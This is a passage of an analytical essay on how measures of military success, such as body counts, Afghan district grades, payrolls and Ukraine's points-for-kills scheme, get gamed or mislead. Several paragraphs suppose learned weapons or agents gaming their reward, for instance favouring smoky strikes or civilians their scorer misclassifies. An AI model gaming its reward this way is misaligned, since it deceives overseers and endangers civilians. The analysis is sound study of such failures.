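Enemy casualties still matter in a war of attrition, because an army that loses soldiers and equipment faster than it can replace them will eventually have too few to fight with. The number of enemy dead is then part of what the commander is trying to change, which makes it a better measure than tons of bombs dropped. Sayers (2022) returned to the use of casualties as a measure in *Body Counts* because, after Russia invaded Ukraine, people were arguing about how many troops and weapons Russia had lost and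 how it would replace them.

This defence requires someone to estimate replacements as well as losses, and to check both independently of the units that report them. In Vietnam it also required that the Vietnamese Communists would give up at some level of losses that American forces could inflict. American strategy assumed such a level existed, but even a perfectly accurate count could not have shown where it was.

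### What carries over to machines

Officers inflated their reports to win promotion or avoid dismissal. A program has no career to protect, so it would have no incentive to misreport a strike unless its reward depended on the report. Suppose a learned agent earns points whenever its own camera records a target as destroyed. If smoke hides a vehicle and the software counts it as destroyed, training will favour shots that raise a lot of smoke. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as it did when Osei's cleaning robot hid dirt under a rug. Acemoglu and colleagues quote an economist's rule against performance pay for anyone who "both diagnoses and cures the problem". The rule applies equally to a weapon that assesses its own strikes.

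The Colombian murders are harder to apply to autonomous weapons. Soldiers killed people they knew to be civilians and planted guns on them because they knew what would persuade an investigator. A weapon that matches sensor readings to a target profile doesn't plant evidence or know that its target is a civilian, but it may still kill a civilian who fits the profile and record the death as a success. For a learned agent, α would be the chance that its scoring system accepts a civilian as a combatant. If civilians are easier to find and hit than combatants, the agent earns more reward by striking them wherever α is high enough, as with the decoys that drew all six munitions in the earlier example.

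Of the ways to game a body count, changing tactics applies most directly to autonomous weapons because it requires no false report. A commander might send troops where bodies are easiest to get, and an agent might likewise fire at trucks instead of launchers to raise its score. The hamlet system is also a close precedent for automated targeting. A computer turned field reports into a grade that helped decide where bombs fell, and the results show that a score can direct force badly even when nobody is gaming it.

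People and programs also differ in how they stop pursuing a measure. Weyand could ignore the body count because he understood what it was for, and Colombian soldiers could see after 2008 that they might go to prison. A deployed agent with fixed behaviour would not respond to the measure's purpose or to the threat of punishment until someone changed its software. But that correction could reach every copy at once, whereas Colombia had to investigate thousands of soldiers.

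Officers who use autonomous weapons will still have careers to advance. If a headquarters ranks units by kills, a commander could loosen a target profile, use the weapon in a crowded area or record everyone it kills as an enemy. The people around the weapon could repeat all three failures even if it followed its instructions exactly.

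## Historical records: measuring progress in Iraq and Afghanistan

General Tommy Franks, who led the American invasion of Afghanistan, said in 2002 that his forces did not do body counts. But American and allied headquarters there and in Iraq counted many other things, including attacks, trained local troops, districts under government control, money spent and raids on insurgent leaders, because, as in Vietnam, there was no front line to show who was winning. Jonathan Schroden, an analyst who worked on measuring progress in both wars, wrote in the journal of the Naval War College (2011) that governments also need evidence of progress to keep the public's support, since a counterinsurgency usually lasts longer than a conventional war.

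Each number was a proxy, and each could improve for the wrong reason.

| What headquarters counted | What it stood for | How it could improve without progress |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgent attacks | A weaker enemy | Insurgents who control a valley have nobody there to attack |
| Soldiers and police on the rolls | A government that can defend itself | Officers keep absent or invented men on the payroll |
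| Districts under government control | Government authority | Officials hold the district centre and little else |
| Money spent | Reconstruction | Officials choose projects that absorb money quickly |
| Raids, and leaders killed or captured | A disrupted insurgency | Replacements take over, or staff call more people leaders |

For *A Knock on the Door* (2011), Alex Strick van Linschoten and Felix Kuehn reviewed 22 months of press releases from the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan. They found that ISAF used the word "leader" so broadly that the counts of leaders were hard to interpret.

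The amount of money spent in Afghanistan was a measure of effort, and sometimes of dependence on outside support. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that Congress created in 2008, published its final report in December 2025. According to ECNS's *Report reveals U.S. blunders in Afghanistan* (2026), a hostile commentary from a Chinese state outlet, SIGAR found that officials had treated rapid spending as progress, which fuelled corruption. In TRT World's *What Afghanistan reveals about America’s unfinished wars*, Jordan Kane, who worked on SIGAR's studies of the war, says that about 60 percent of reconstruction money went to security, and that 91 percent of that went to sustaining the Afghan army and police. Those forces collapsed when the support ended.

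### From field reports to a coloured map

Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the Naval War College, spent six weeks with assessment staffs in Afghanistan in 2010 and described their methods in the same issue as Schroden. Under one regional system, assessors answered a list of questions, coded each answer from 1 to 5 and averaged the codes. Regional commands rated security, governance and development separately by colour, and gave an overall colour that matched the average of the three. Senior commanders usually received a map with every district in one of five colours.

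Downes-Martin called this "junk arithmetic". The codes put answers in order but do not measure the distance between them. He compared it to adding officers' pay grades, where a major (grade 4) and a captain (grade 3) would together equal a brigadier general (grade 7).

Averaging the scores can make the ranking of districts depend on the arbitrary numbers given to each category. Suppose District A scores 2 for governance and 5 for security, an average of 3.5, while District B scores 4 for both and ranks higher. If staff code the top category as 10 instead of 5, A averages 6 and overtakes B, even though the order of the categories hasn't changed.

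Averages also hide changes that cancel out. If security falls from 4 to 2 while development rises from 2 to 4, the district's average stays the same, and so does its colour. One assessment described the Afghan police as "nearly 100 percent filled" although the force had too many patrolmen and too few officers and sergeants. The colour scale could not represent a district split evenly between government and insurgency supporters, and one staff proposed grading such a district as neutral.

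Many officers ignored the margins of error in district polls and claimed trends from small changes. The margins were about 10 percentage points, and Downes-Martin advised against claiming a trend unless a result moved by about 20. This rule is cautious, since the usual margin for the difference between two independent polls would be √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. One display let staff mark a trend as improving, static or declining, with no option for "unknown". The officer in charge explained that the military does not like to admit it does not know.

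Some of the underlying numbers were made up. A head of planning at a civilian organization told Downes-Martin that he invented whatever figures he lacked, and that nobody ever gave him feedback on what he sent. When a colonel asked troops whether they had collected all the requested data or invented some, they shuffled their feet and one replied, "Is this a trick question, sir?" These people seem mainly to have been trying to get through an impossible list of requests, unlike the officers in Vietnam who inflated body counts to protect their careers.

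Schroden thought the problem was a self-perpetuating cycle that better indicators would not fix. The Army's manual offered only one model for a formal assessment, which averaged numbers in different units using subjective weights and treated every action as independent of the others. Staff officers with no training in assessment copied it, commanders found the results useless and lost interest, and so nobody senior demanded a better manual. At one conference, participants listed more than twenty competing assessments of the whole Afghan campaign. Schroden recommended that the military stop all assessments until it had fixed this cycle.

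Ben Connable, a RAND Corporation analyst, reached a similar view of the data after comparing Vietnam and Afghanistan. The summary of his study in Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) blames an overreliance on aggregated numbers that were often inaccurate and misleading.

None of them objected to numbers as such. Commanders whom RAND interviewed for another study valued quantitative analysis for logistics and for protecting troops, but much less for judging whether they were winning, according to a text posted by Strategic Study India (2014). Downes-Martin's explanation is that no tested theory connects attacks or school openings to the survival of a government years later. In a small engagement, by contrast, physics and long experience connect an action to its effect, which appears within days at most. He compares assessment staffs to a seventeenth-century gunner who could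 measure his powder and the angle of his barrel but, living before Newton, had no theory for predicting where the ball would land.

### What the insiders said

The best-known accusations of deliberate distortion come from interviews that SIGAR conducted for its studies. The *Washington Post* sued for the records and obtained those of more than 400 interviews, which Craig Whitlock published in December 2019 as *The Afghanistan Papers*. Bob Crowley, an Army colonel who advised on counterinsurgency in 2013 and 2014, said that officials altered every data point to present the best possible picture. A National Security Council official said that people manipulated the measures throughout the war. He said officials presented suicide bombings in Kabul as a sign of Taliban desperation and rising American deaths as proof that troops were on the offensive.

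If officials count both a rise and a fall in violence as success, they cannot use the number to judge progress. But the interviewees were looking back on a war that had gone badly, and a general statement such as Crowley's does not establish who changed which figure. "Altered" could mean that someone falsified a report for gain, which is gaming, or that officials waited for the results and then publicized whichever true number looked best. Honest recording errors can produce the same false impression. Records of particular indicators make it easier to distinguish these explanations.

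### The fall in attacks that did not happen

In January 2013 ISAF reported that "enemy-initiated attacks" had fallen by 7 percent in 2012. It later removed the report from its website without explanation, and the Associated Press (2013) asked why. On 26 February officials said that clerical errors had produced the decline and that the number of attacks had not changed. CBS News reported that ISAF's spokesman, Jamie Graybeal, said the database had left out some attacks recorded during operations that Afghan forces carried out alone. ISAF did not publish exact totals, but Talking Points Memo's *Taliban Attacks Not Down After All* estimated from ISAF's charts that there were more than 28,000 attacks. If that was a year's total, the database had left out roughly 2,000.

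ISAF was handing the fighting over to Afghan forces at the time, which can by itself lower the number of attacks ISAF records. Suppose insurgents attack 1,000 times every year. ISAF records all 1,000 attacks in the first year, but only 930 in the second because Afghan units face the other 70 alone. The count falls by 7 percent although the number of attacks has not changed, and this error favours the people reporting the count even if nobody cheats.

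The published evidence is consistent with an honest error. ISAF said it found the mistake in a quality check, though it corrected the public record only after a journalist asked. By then Defense Secretary Leon Panetta had publicly repeated the claim, according to West Hawaii Today. Even a complete count would have left out bombs that troops found and cleared before they exploded, because ISAF's definition excluded them. Better bomb detection would therefore lower the attack count even if insurgents planted as many bombs as before.

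A week after the correction, ISAF announced that it would stop publishing the statistic. According to Business Recorder, Graybeal denied that the error was the reason and said the data would become less accurate as Afghan forces did more on their own. That is a sound reason, since the same gap in the data had caused the error. But he also told reporters that a tally of attacks was not the most complete measure of progress. As an alternative, he said that about 80 percent of attacks now took place in areas where less than 20 percent of Afghans lived, RFE/RL reported. General Joseph Dunford, ISAF's new commander, used the same statistic in a statement published by CENTCOM, the American headquarters for the region, alongside figures on schooling, health care and mobile phones.

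The new statistic has some merit if the aim is to protect the population. A report to the UN Security Council (2013) gave a similar one, that the ten most violent districts had about 35 percent of the attacks but only 3 percent of the population. But if attacks doubled everywhere, both statistics would stay the same. Without figures for earlier years, they also can't show whether violence was moving away from towns. The numbers may well have been correct, but ISAF emphasized them only after the earlier indicator had stopped showing progress.

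Changing whom an indicator covers can have a similar effect. *Continuing Conflict Is Not Victory* reports, among its figures for 2013, a 6 percent fall in attacks on foreign forces from one half-year to the next. But by then insurgents were mainly attacking Afghan forces, and they killed 4 percent more civilians than in 2012.

### Ghost soldiers

Afghan payrolls included "ghost" soldiers and police, who were invented people, men who had died or deserted, or men who collected their pay and stayed at home. In a letter to the US defense secretary, SIGAR (2016) compared the Afghan forces' official strength that June, 319,595, with an Afghan official's estimate to the Associated Press of about 120,000. The police chief of Helmand province said that 40 to 50 percent of the roughly 26,000 personnel assigned there "did not exist physically" when he asked for help during operations.

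That would be between 10,400 and 13,000 people. A month later, the provincial governor said that officials had found at least 400 ghosts and removed them from the rolls. The two claims are compatible, because an unfinished search would find only some of the ghosts, and the police chief may also have counted real men who failed to turn up. But they give little basis for a national total. Task & Purpose later wrote that SIGAR had found nearly 200,000 ghosts among almost 350,000 personnel. The 2016 letter does not support so firm a number, since it only compares the official strength with one official's estimate.

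Some of this was deliberate gaming. Commanders could pocket the salaries of missing men, and a longer roll brought more funding, equipment and support staff, as Task & Purpose explains. SIGAR identified schemes to divert pay and several hundred police records that had been tampered with. But poor record-keeping also left dead men and deserters on the rolls, and a payroll clerk far from the front could not easily tell fraud from poor record-keeping.

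The Pentagon's remedy was to tie pay to fingerprints and other biometric records. It told Afghan ministries that it would not fund the salary of anyone without an identity number linked to a complete record. According to Stars and Stripes, the Pentagon assured SIGAR that several such efforts were under way. But a fingerprint can prove only that a soldier exists, not that he is at his post, and SIGAR had already warned that the systems would work only if they also held accurate data on attendance and departures.

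The biometric checks eventually lowered the count. In July 2019 SIGAR reported that official strength had dropped by about 42,000 after the US command stopped relying on the Afghan ministries' own figures and counted only people validated by a new payroll system. Some of the 42,000 may have been real soldiers who weren't yet enrolled, so the drop doesn't measure the number of ghost soldiers, but it shows how much a total can depend on who reports it. In July 2021, about five weeks before the Taliban entered Kabul, President Biden still spoke of 300,000 Afghan troops.

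### The end of district-control reporting

From late 2015 the American command in Kabul graded each of Afghanistan's roughly 400 districts on a five-step scale, from government control through "contested" to insurgent control. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) published the totals in its quarterly reports. The share of districts under government control or influence fell from about 72 percent in November 2015 to about 54 percent in October 2018.

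In November 2017 the American commander, General John Nicholson, set a goal of bringing 80 percent of the population under government control within two years. The share was about 64 percent at the time and was essentially unchanged in October 2018. Early in 2018 the command told SIGAR not to publish the district figures, but after criticism it released them and called the restriction a mistake. In April 2019 SIGAR reported that the command had stopped producing the assessments because they were of limited use to the commander in making decisions. SIGAR's head, John Sopko, compared this to turning off the scoreboard at a football game.

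The command had a case for dropping its district grades. They relied partly on the judgment of advisers who could not visit many districts. By 2019 American policy also aimed at a negotiated settlement, and a count of districts does not measure progress toward one. Nothing suggests that anyone falsified the grades, and a headquarters trying to game them would probably have reported better ones. But the command dropped them after they had declined for three years, and did not publish a replacement that outsiders could compare with the old figures. Even flawed grades can show a trend if their flaws stay the same from one quarter to the next.

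### Unidentified people as enemies

Headquarters that count enemies killed must also decide how to classify the unidentified dead. In *Secret "Kill List" Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (2012), Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the *New York Times* described how the American government did this for drone strikes. According to several officials, its method in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths.

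In 2015 The Intercept published *The Drone Papers*, based on leaked military documents that included figures for Operation Haymaker, an American campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013 its airstrikes killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets. The source of the leak said that the military labelled the others "enemy killed in action" unless evidence emerged that they were not enemies. Some of them may have been fighters, so the figures do not show how many civilians were killed.

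The US government denied having such a rule. In July 2016, when the Director of National Intelligence published casualty totals for strikes outside the main war zones, he stated that officials did not assume every man of military age near a target was a combatant. His statement may describe different strikes or a later practice. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the individual case files.

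Suppose headquarters does use such a default, and strikes kill 100 people, of whom 20 are civilians. If investigators prove the innocence of one civilian in ten, the record shows 2 civilians and 98 enemies. If nobody investigates, it shows 100 enemies. The less investigators check, the more precise the strikes appear, even if every analyst follows the rule honestly. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues applied to Colombia, α was the ease with which a dead civilian could pass for a rebel, and it would be 0.9 in the first case. An engineer who trained a target classifier on such records would be giving it most of those civilians as examples of correct targets.

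### Where incident data proved informative

Incident reports from Iraq helped explain why violence there fell sharply in 2007, which the colour-coded maps could not do. The fall came after the United States sent about 30,000 more troops, known as the "surge", and supporters of the policy credited those troops. Others credited the Sunni Awakening, in which former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda and joined local guard units called the Sons of Iraq. Still others argued that sectarian killing had already driven Sunnis and Shia apart.

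In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro compared these explanations using declassified incident reports and interviews with 70 officers who had served there. Violence usually fell faster after the Sons of Iraq formed in an area than it had before, which the troop increase alone does not explain. But earlier attempts by Sunni tribes to change sides had failed without enough American protection. They concluded that the surge and the Awakening had each needed the other.

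Comparing an area with itself removes some of the error in the data. If units record a share r of the true number of attacks N, the change they observe is

(r × N₂) / (r × N₁) = N₂ / N₁.

Incomplete records can show a correct trend because the unknown r cancels, but only if r stays the same. In Afghanistan in 2012, r changed. Biddle and colleagues also asked a narrower question than whether the coalition was winning and used the interviews to check what the numbers might mean.

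Other researchers have also obtained useful results from detailed data. A study described in War on the Rocks used three years of mobile-phone records to estimate how violence affected businesses in Afghanistan.

### Proposed remedies

Using several indicators is the simplest remedy, and it makes gaming harder if the indicators come from different sources. *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* (2013), by Paul, Clarke and colleagues at RAND, extends this approach by scoring a campaign on a list of good and bad factors. The scorecard separated every win from every loss in their set of historical insurgencies, but they warn that this does not guarantee correct predictions. Researchers who already know the outcomes can find factors that fit them, and nobody can check the score against the result until the war ends.

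Schroden and Connable preferred written assessments to coloured charts. They used "narrative" to mean something like a research paper, with an argument and evidence, rather than a commander's opinion. Small Wars Journal's *Why Do We Often Fail to Correctly Measure Success in Wars?* describes Connable's version, "contextual assessment", as an alternative to centralized, quantitative reporting. In a written assessment, an analyst can explain that a district is quiet because the Taliban control it. But a written assessment can also be as optimistic as any chart, and it takes longer to check.

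To counter optimism, Downes-Martin proposed that one team make the strongest case that an area would stay stable after foreign troops left, and another the strongest case that it would not. A senior assessor would decide between them and record the reasons. Patrols would receive topics to report on instead of long lists of numbers to fill in. He also wanted separate staff to handle requests from higher headquarters, because otherwise those requests would take up all the time for judging the command's own progress.

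Evidence that these changes improved decisions is thin. ISAF's assessment group had begun writing narrative quarterly reports by 2011, but Schroden noted that the reports were classified, so outsiders could not compare them with the charts. Nobody tested the two methods side by side in similar regions. There is better evidence for independent checking, since the biometric payroll removed tens of thousands of names. But SIGAR's warnings had little visible effect on the course of the war, and an auditor who corrects a troop count may still be unable to tell whether those troops will fight.

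The American military services issued a new joint manual on assessing operations in April 2026 (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026). The Afghanistan War Commission, created by Congress, may provide a fuller account of the Afghan measures, since its task includes analysing the metrics that officials used to judge progress. Its final report is now due in August 2027, according to *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission* (Chaudhary and Jackson, 2026).

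## Records from current wars: points for kills and counts of targets struck

American units in Vietnam earned beer, leave and promotions for high body counts, mostly by custom. Ukraine has put a similar exchange in writing. Since August 2024 its government has run a programme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, in which military units earn points for verified hits on Russian targets and spend them on new equipment. A unit's income is

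points = v₁n₁ + v₂n₂ + …,

where n₁ is the number of verified hits on the first kind of target and v₁ is what the government pays for each. The score in the example of trucks, launchers and decoys had the same form, but here people pursue it.

### From strike to purchase

A crew needs two videos of its attack, one from the attacking drone as it approaches and one from a second drone showing the result, according to Shevko (2025) in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, an opinion piece that quotes several pilots and commanders. The unit uploads both to Delta, the military's system for sharing battlefield information. Analysts in Kyiv verify each strike and award different numbers of points for hitting a target and destroying it, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The unit spends its points in an online store called Brave1 Market, and the defence ministry pays the manufacturer.

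Barker (2025) reports in the New York Times article *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* that in June 2025 a basic exploding drone cost 1.3 points and a heavy "Vampire" bomber cost 43. One brigade, the Birds of the Magyar, said it had hit about 6,500 targets in May, earned more than 25,000 points and exchanged them for 600 Vampires. At those prices, a unit that earns 12 points for killing a soldier recovers the cost of its basic drones if about one in nine makes a verified kill, compared with about two in three if a kill earns 2 points.

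Units use their points to buy weapons, so those that do well at the rewarded tasks can do more of them the next month. In most reinforcement learning, the reward only tells the agent how well it did. A pilot quoted by Shevko compared the scheme to football's Premier League, because a unit that starts without drones can't earn the points to buy them. But points only supplement ordinary supplies, and in mid-2025 many units got only about 20 percent of their drones this way. Points are also not the only incentive. A battalion commander said in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026) that crews may also receive cash for destroyed equipment.

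### What a target has been worth

The government changes the point values as the war changes, and published accounts of them conflict. By May 2026 the values were classified, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*. The table combines figures reported in 2025, including some from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), with two later changes described by Laichter (2026) in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*.

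| Date | Target | Points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Soldier killed | 2, or 3 | Barker; Shevko gives 3 |
| October 2024 | Soldier killed | 6 | Barker |
| May 2025 | Soldier killed | 12 | Barker; Laichter dates the doubling to September |
| June 2025 | Drone operator killed | 3.2 | An officer quoted by Shevko |
| July 2025 | Tank destroyed / damaged | 40 / 20 | BBC |
| July 2025 | Rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 | BBC |
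| August 2025 | Tank destroyed | 8 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| August 2025 | Drone operator killed | 25 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| October 2025 | Soldier killed / wounded | 12 / 8 | Barker |
| October 2025 | Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | Barker |
| October 2025 | Drone operator killed / wounded | 25 / 15 | Barker |
| October 2025 | Tank destroyed / damaged | 40 / 20 | Barker |
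| October 2025 | Rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 70 | Barker |
| April 2026 | Drone operator killed | Twice an infantryman | Laichter |
| December 2026 | Jet-powered attack drone shot down | Five times a piston-engine one | Laichter |

The date of the rise to 12 points is uncertain. Shevko reported it in June 2025, but the agency that runs the store told the BBC in July that killing a soldier earned 6. The single report of 8 points for a tank is hard to reconcile with the 40 reported before and after it. The April 2026 rule is puzzling too, because 25 points was already about twice 12.

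The higher value for soldiers corrected a misspecified reward. Shevko writes that some drone teams early on chased armoured vehicles while ignoring infantry who were getting dangerously close. If a tank earned 40 points and a soldier 2, a crew that cared only about points would go for the tank unless the soldier was more than 20 times as easy to hit. With soldiers at 12 points, that threshold would fall to about 3.3 times.

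Russia adapted too, pulling its vehicles back from the front and sending forward small groups on foot or on motorcycles. As a result, the original weights came to favour targets that had nearly disappeared. The fivefold reward for jet drones is a similar response to a new Russian weapon.

### Claimed results

By April 2026 about 95 percent of Ukraine's drone units had joined the scheme, according to Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped devise it when he was digital minister. Laichter reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the store's first year and that more than 400 of them received around 500,000 items.

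The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* reported an official claim that participating teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025. ArmyInform's *Record ‘ePoints’* (2026) reported Fedorov's claim that more than 33,000 soldiers were struck in December. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026) reported his claim that more than 35,300 were killed or seriously wounded in March 2026. He said raising the points for hitting soldiers had "paid off".

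These numbers rest on better evidence than the body counts in Vietnam, because analysts outside the unit review a video of each strike. But they don't show that the points caused the rise. Over the same months Russia sent more infantry forward in small groups, and winter removed the foliage that hides them. The Guardian also reported that the number of participating units rose from 95 in August 2025 to 400, though Shevko had put it at over 420 by the middle of that year. When more units submit videos, the total goes up even if each unit hits no more targets than before. Emil Kastehelmi, a Finnish military analyst, told The Washington Post that Ukraine's reports don't separate the dead from the wounded, and that some of the wounded may return to the front.

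Ukrainian leaders use the totals much as American commanders used theirs, to judge whether the enemy is losing people faster than it can replace them. In 2025 a regimental commander, Yuriy Fedorenko, said Ukraine needed to kill or gravely injure up to 25,000 Russian soldiers a month, roughly the number Russia recruits. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky called about 50,000 a month the "optimal level". Franz-Stefan Gady, an analyst in Vienna, thought it reasonable to assume that Russia was losing more men than it recruited, but said it would not run out of manpower. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment said killing infantry would not by itself win the war.

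### Evidence of gaming

Public evidence that units game the points is thin. It consists mainly of one investigated case, one soldier's complaint and remarks by crews and commanders, and none of it shows how common the practice is.

*Destruction rating*, by Butusov, a Ukrainian journalist who had proposed a rating of this kind, describes the investigated case. In December 2024 a brigade reported more destroyed targets than Ukraine's best-known drone units, and others fighting in the same area objected. The brigade had logged one soldier as killed several times, counted two four-man assault groups whose deaths the video did not show, and marked as destroyed an armoured vehicle that nothing had hit. Reviewers deducted 300 points, enough to buy about seven Vampire drones at June 2025 prices. Checking in Kyiv had lapsed in December because of confusion over who supervised the reviewers.

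Butusov calls these errors and says the brigade really had been outstandingly effective, so the case does not prove that anyone lied, but it shows that video evidence can fail when nobody checks it properly. Rival units caught the problem partly because the rating affected how many drones they received. The organizers then let neighbouring units see and cross-check each other's reports. Butusov warned that this also encourages units to compete for the same targets.

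A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Attacking a disabled vehicle can be useful, because enemy troops may be able to tow it away and repair it. That is a good reason to award more points for destroying a tank than for damaging it. The practice becomes gaming when the vehicle is already beyond repair, which a reviewer may not be able to tell from the video.

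There is better evidence of disputes over shared hits. A drone commander with the call sign Stun told Barker that units had argued in chats over who hit a vehicle first. One of his pilots said that when a vehicle appears, a line of drones is waiting to strike it. Shevko reports more serious effects, including units that withheld intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, leaving positions vulnerable. Fedorenko replied that selfish commanders were to blame, not the points, and that most units cooperate. He described two commanders who each insisted that the other take credit for a contested vehicle.

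The video requirement also affects which tasks earn a reward. A drone pilot told Shevko that his regiment's missions 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines didn't count when nobody could film the result. An officer complained that crews no longer had an incentive to find air-defence systems. Officials have since extended the scheme to tasks other than strikes, such as detecting equipment with reconnaissance drones and moving supplies or wounded soldiers with ground robots.

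Soldiers sometimes do unrewarded work. Stun's pilot described losing an armoured vehicle to another team and then burning the log raft it was towing. "Unfortunately, no points for rafts," he said. He knew that Russian troops use rafts to cross rivers. An agent trained only on the points would have had no reason to burn the raft.

### Prisoners and the wounded

A capture earns 120 points, ten times the reward for a kill. A crew with plenty of drones and time would maximize its points by attempting a capture whenever the chance of success is more than a tenth of the chance of a kill. This encourages crews to spare soldiers who might surrender, and prisoners are useful for exchanges. But the published reports don't show how many captures earned points or whether captures became more frequent.

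The Washington Post describes a video from April 2026 in which a Russian soldier notices a drone just before it reaches him, throws his hands above his head and begins to run. The drone killed him, and the brigade submitted the footage for points. The newspaper could not independently verify the video. Raised hands can mean surrender, but the law protects someone who surrenders clearly and does not try to escape, and the soldier may have panicked. A reviewer who only has to decide whether the strike killed a soldier would not need to decide whether he was surrendering.

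The lower reward for wounding could also encourage units to kill wounded soldiers. If a unit can claim the difference by striking again, the kill earns it 4 more points, and it needs only 1.3 points to get a basic drone. The law forbids attacking soldiers whose wounds have put them out of action. Published accounts do not establish that any unit has made such a strike for points. They also differ on whether killing still earns more than wounding, since Fedorov has described a single reward for killing or severely wounding a soldier.

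### The legal defence

Two US Army lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, defend the scheme in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025). They argue that the videos discourage crimes by creating a permanent record that investigators can use to check whether a strike was lawful. Soldiers who must document their attacks to obtain better weapons therefore have a practical interest in following the law. Buying through an official store also gives the state a chance to review the equipment.

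Their argument depends on the scheme awarding points only for lawful strikes, which they say is "presumably" the case. They concede that a unit may be able to leave out questionable footage, and that crews might attack on incomplete intelligence to earn points. They expect scarce munitions to limit hasty strikes, but a unit can earn more munitions by scoring points. The record is therefore most useful for strikes that a unit chooses to submit, and a unit has the most reason to leave out unlawful ones.

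### From strike videos to machine objectives

In April 2026 Fedorov said that the verified videos also form a dataset for training AI models, according to Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). He did not specify which models or what they are trained to do, and there is no public evidence that engineers use the point values as a training reward.

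The point values could still influence a model by affecting which examples it is trained on. Suppose crews consider 100 possible targets, hold fire on 30 because they look civilian or doubtful, and strike 70. If they film 50 of those strikes well enough to earn points, a model trained only on that footage would learn from 50 strikes and from none of the 30 cases in which a person decided not to shoot. The footage would also contain more of whatever earned the most points at the time. When Russian tactics change, the ministry can announce new values and crews can respond the next day, but a model trained on the old videos keeps the old priorities until someone retrains it. Engineers can correct for these biases by adding other footage and weighting the examples.

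The points may also encourage crews to use such models. Fedorov told Barker that units could now earn points for destroying targets with AI guidance.

### A thousand targets in a day

At the start of its war with Iran, on 28 February 2026, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, by Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), cites reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours.

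A count of targets struck measures how much force was delivered and how quickly. Planners wanted speed so that they could paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. But the count does not show whether the strikes paralysed those forces, whether each target was destroyed, or whether each target was a military objective.

On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Iranian authorities have claimed 168 to 180 deaths, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon had not released its investigation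 by late September, and the published account of it comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

According to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026), the school's land was part of a neighbouring naval base until 2015. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017 and that the school had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. One intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

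The officials said the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalize targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, cutting the team at Central Command, which ran the operation, from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the site, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

AI's role is disputed. Central Command used Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps prepare target lists. With it, work that had taken staff hours took several minutes. Officials said some personnel relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The published findings do not show that an AI system misidentified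 the school. Woodcock and Dorsey likewise argue that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but helped turn it into a strike faster, with fewer chances to check it.

UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

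If Central Command's total included every site it hit, the school raised the total just as a naval headquarters would have. Removing it would lower a count of 1,000 to 999. The same total can also result from very different amounts of care. Suppose 10 of 1,000 listed targets are wrong and a careful review catches 80 percent of the errors it examines. If reviewers examine the whole list, an average of 2 errors remain. If they have time for only 200 entries chosen at random, an average of 8.4 remain. If planners replace the targets that reviewers remove, the command reports 1,000 targets struck in both cases.

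If targets rejected in review are not replaced, careful review lowers the count, so a commander judged on the count would have a reason to skip the review. Nothing published shows that anyone at Central Command was judged this way, so the strike is not evidence of gaming. The error was in the target record, which still described the building as a naval facility years after it had become a school.

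## Fielded weapons: sensor signatures as stand-ins for lawful targets

The database entry for the school in Minab gave a place and a type of target. A fielded autonomous weapon usually stores only the type, as a pattern of sensor readings, and attacks whatever produces that pattern in the area where someone has sent it.

Landmines use the simplest form of such a target profile, exploding when something heavier than a set weight presses on them. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper from Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns on weapons, gives typical thresholds of 10 kilograms for an anti-personnel mine and 150 kilograms for an anti-vehicle mine. The designers meant these mines for enemy soldiers and enemy vehicles, but the mines sense only weight, so a child can set off the first kind and a school bus the second.

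Article 36 explains that a very narrow profile may miss real targets whose readings don't match it closely enough, while a crude one matches more things that nobody meant to attack. A commander who uses a crude profile therefore has to be stricter about where the weapon operates.

### Radar emissions

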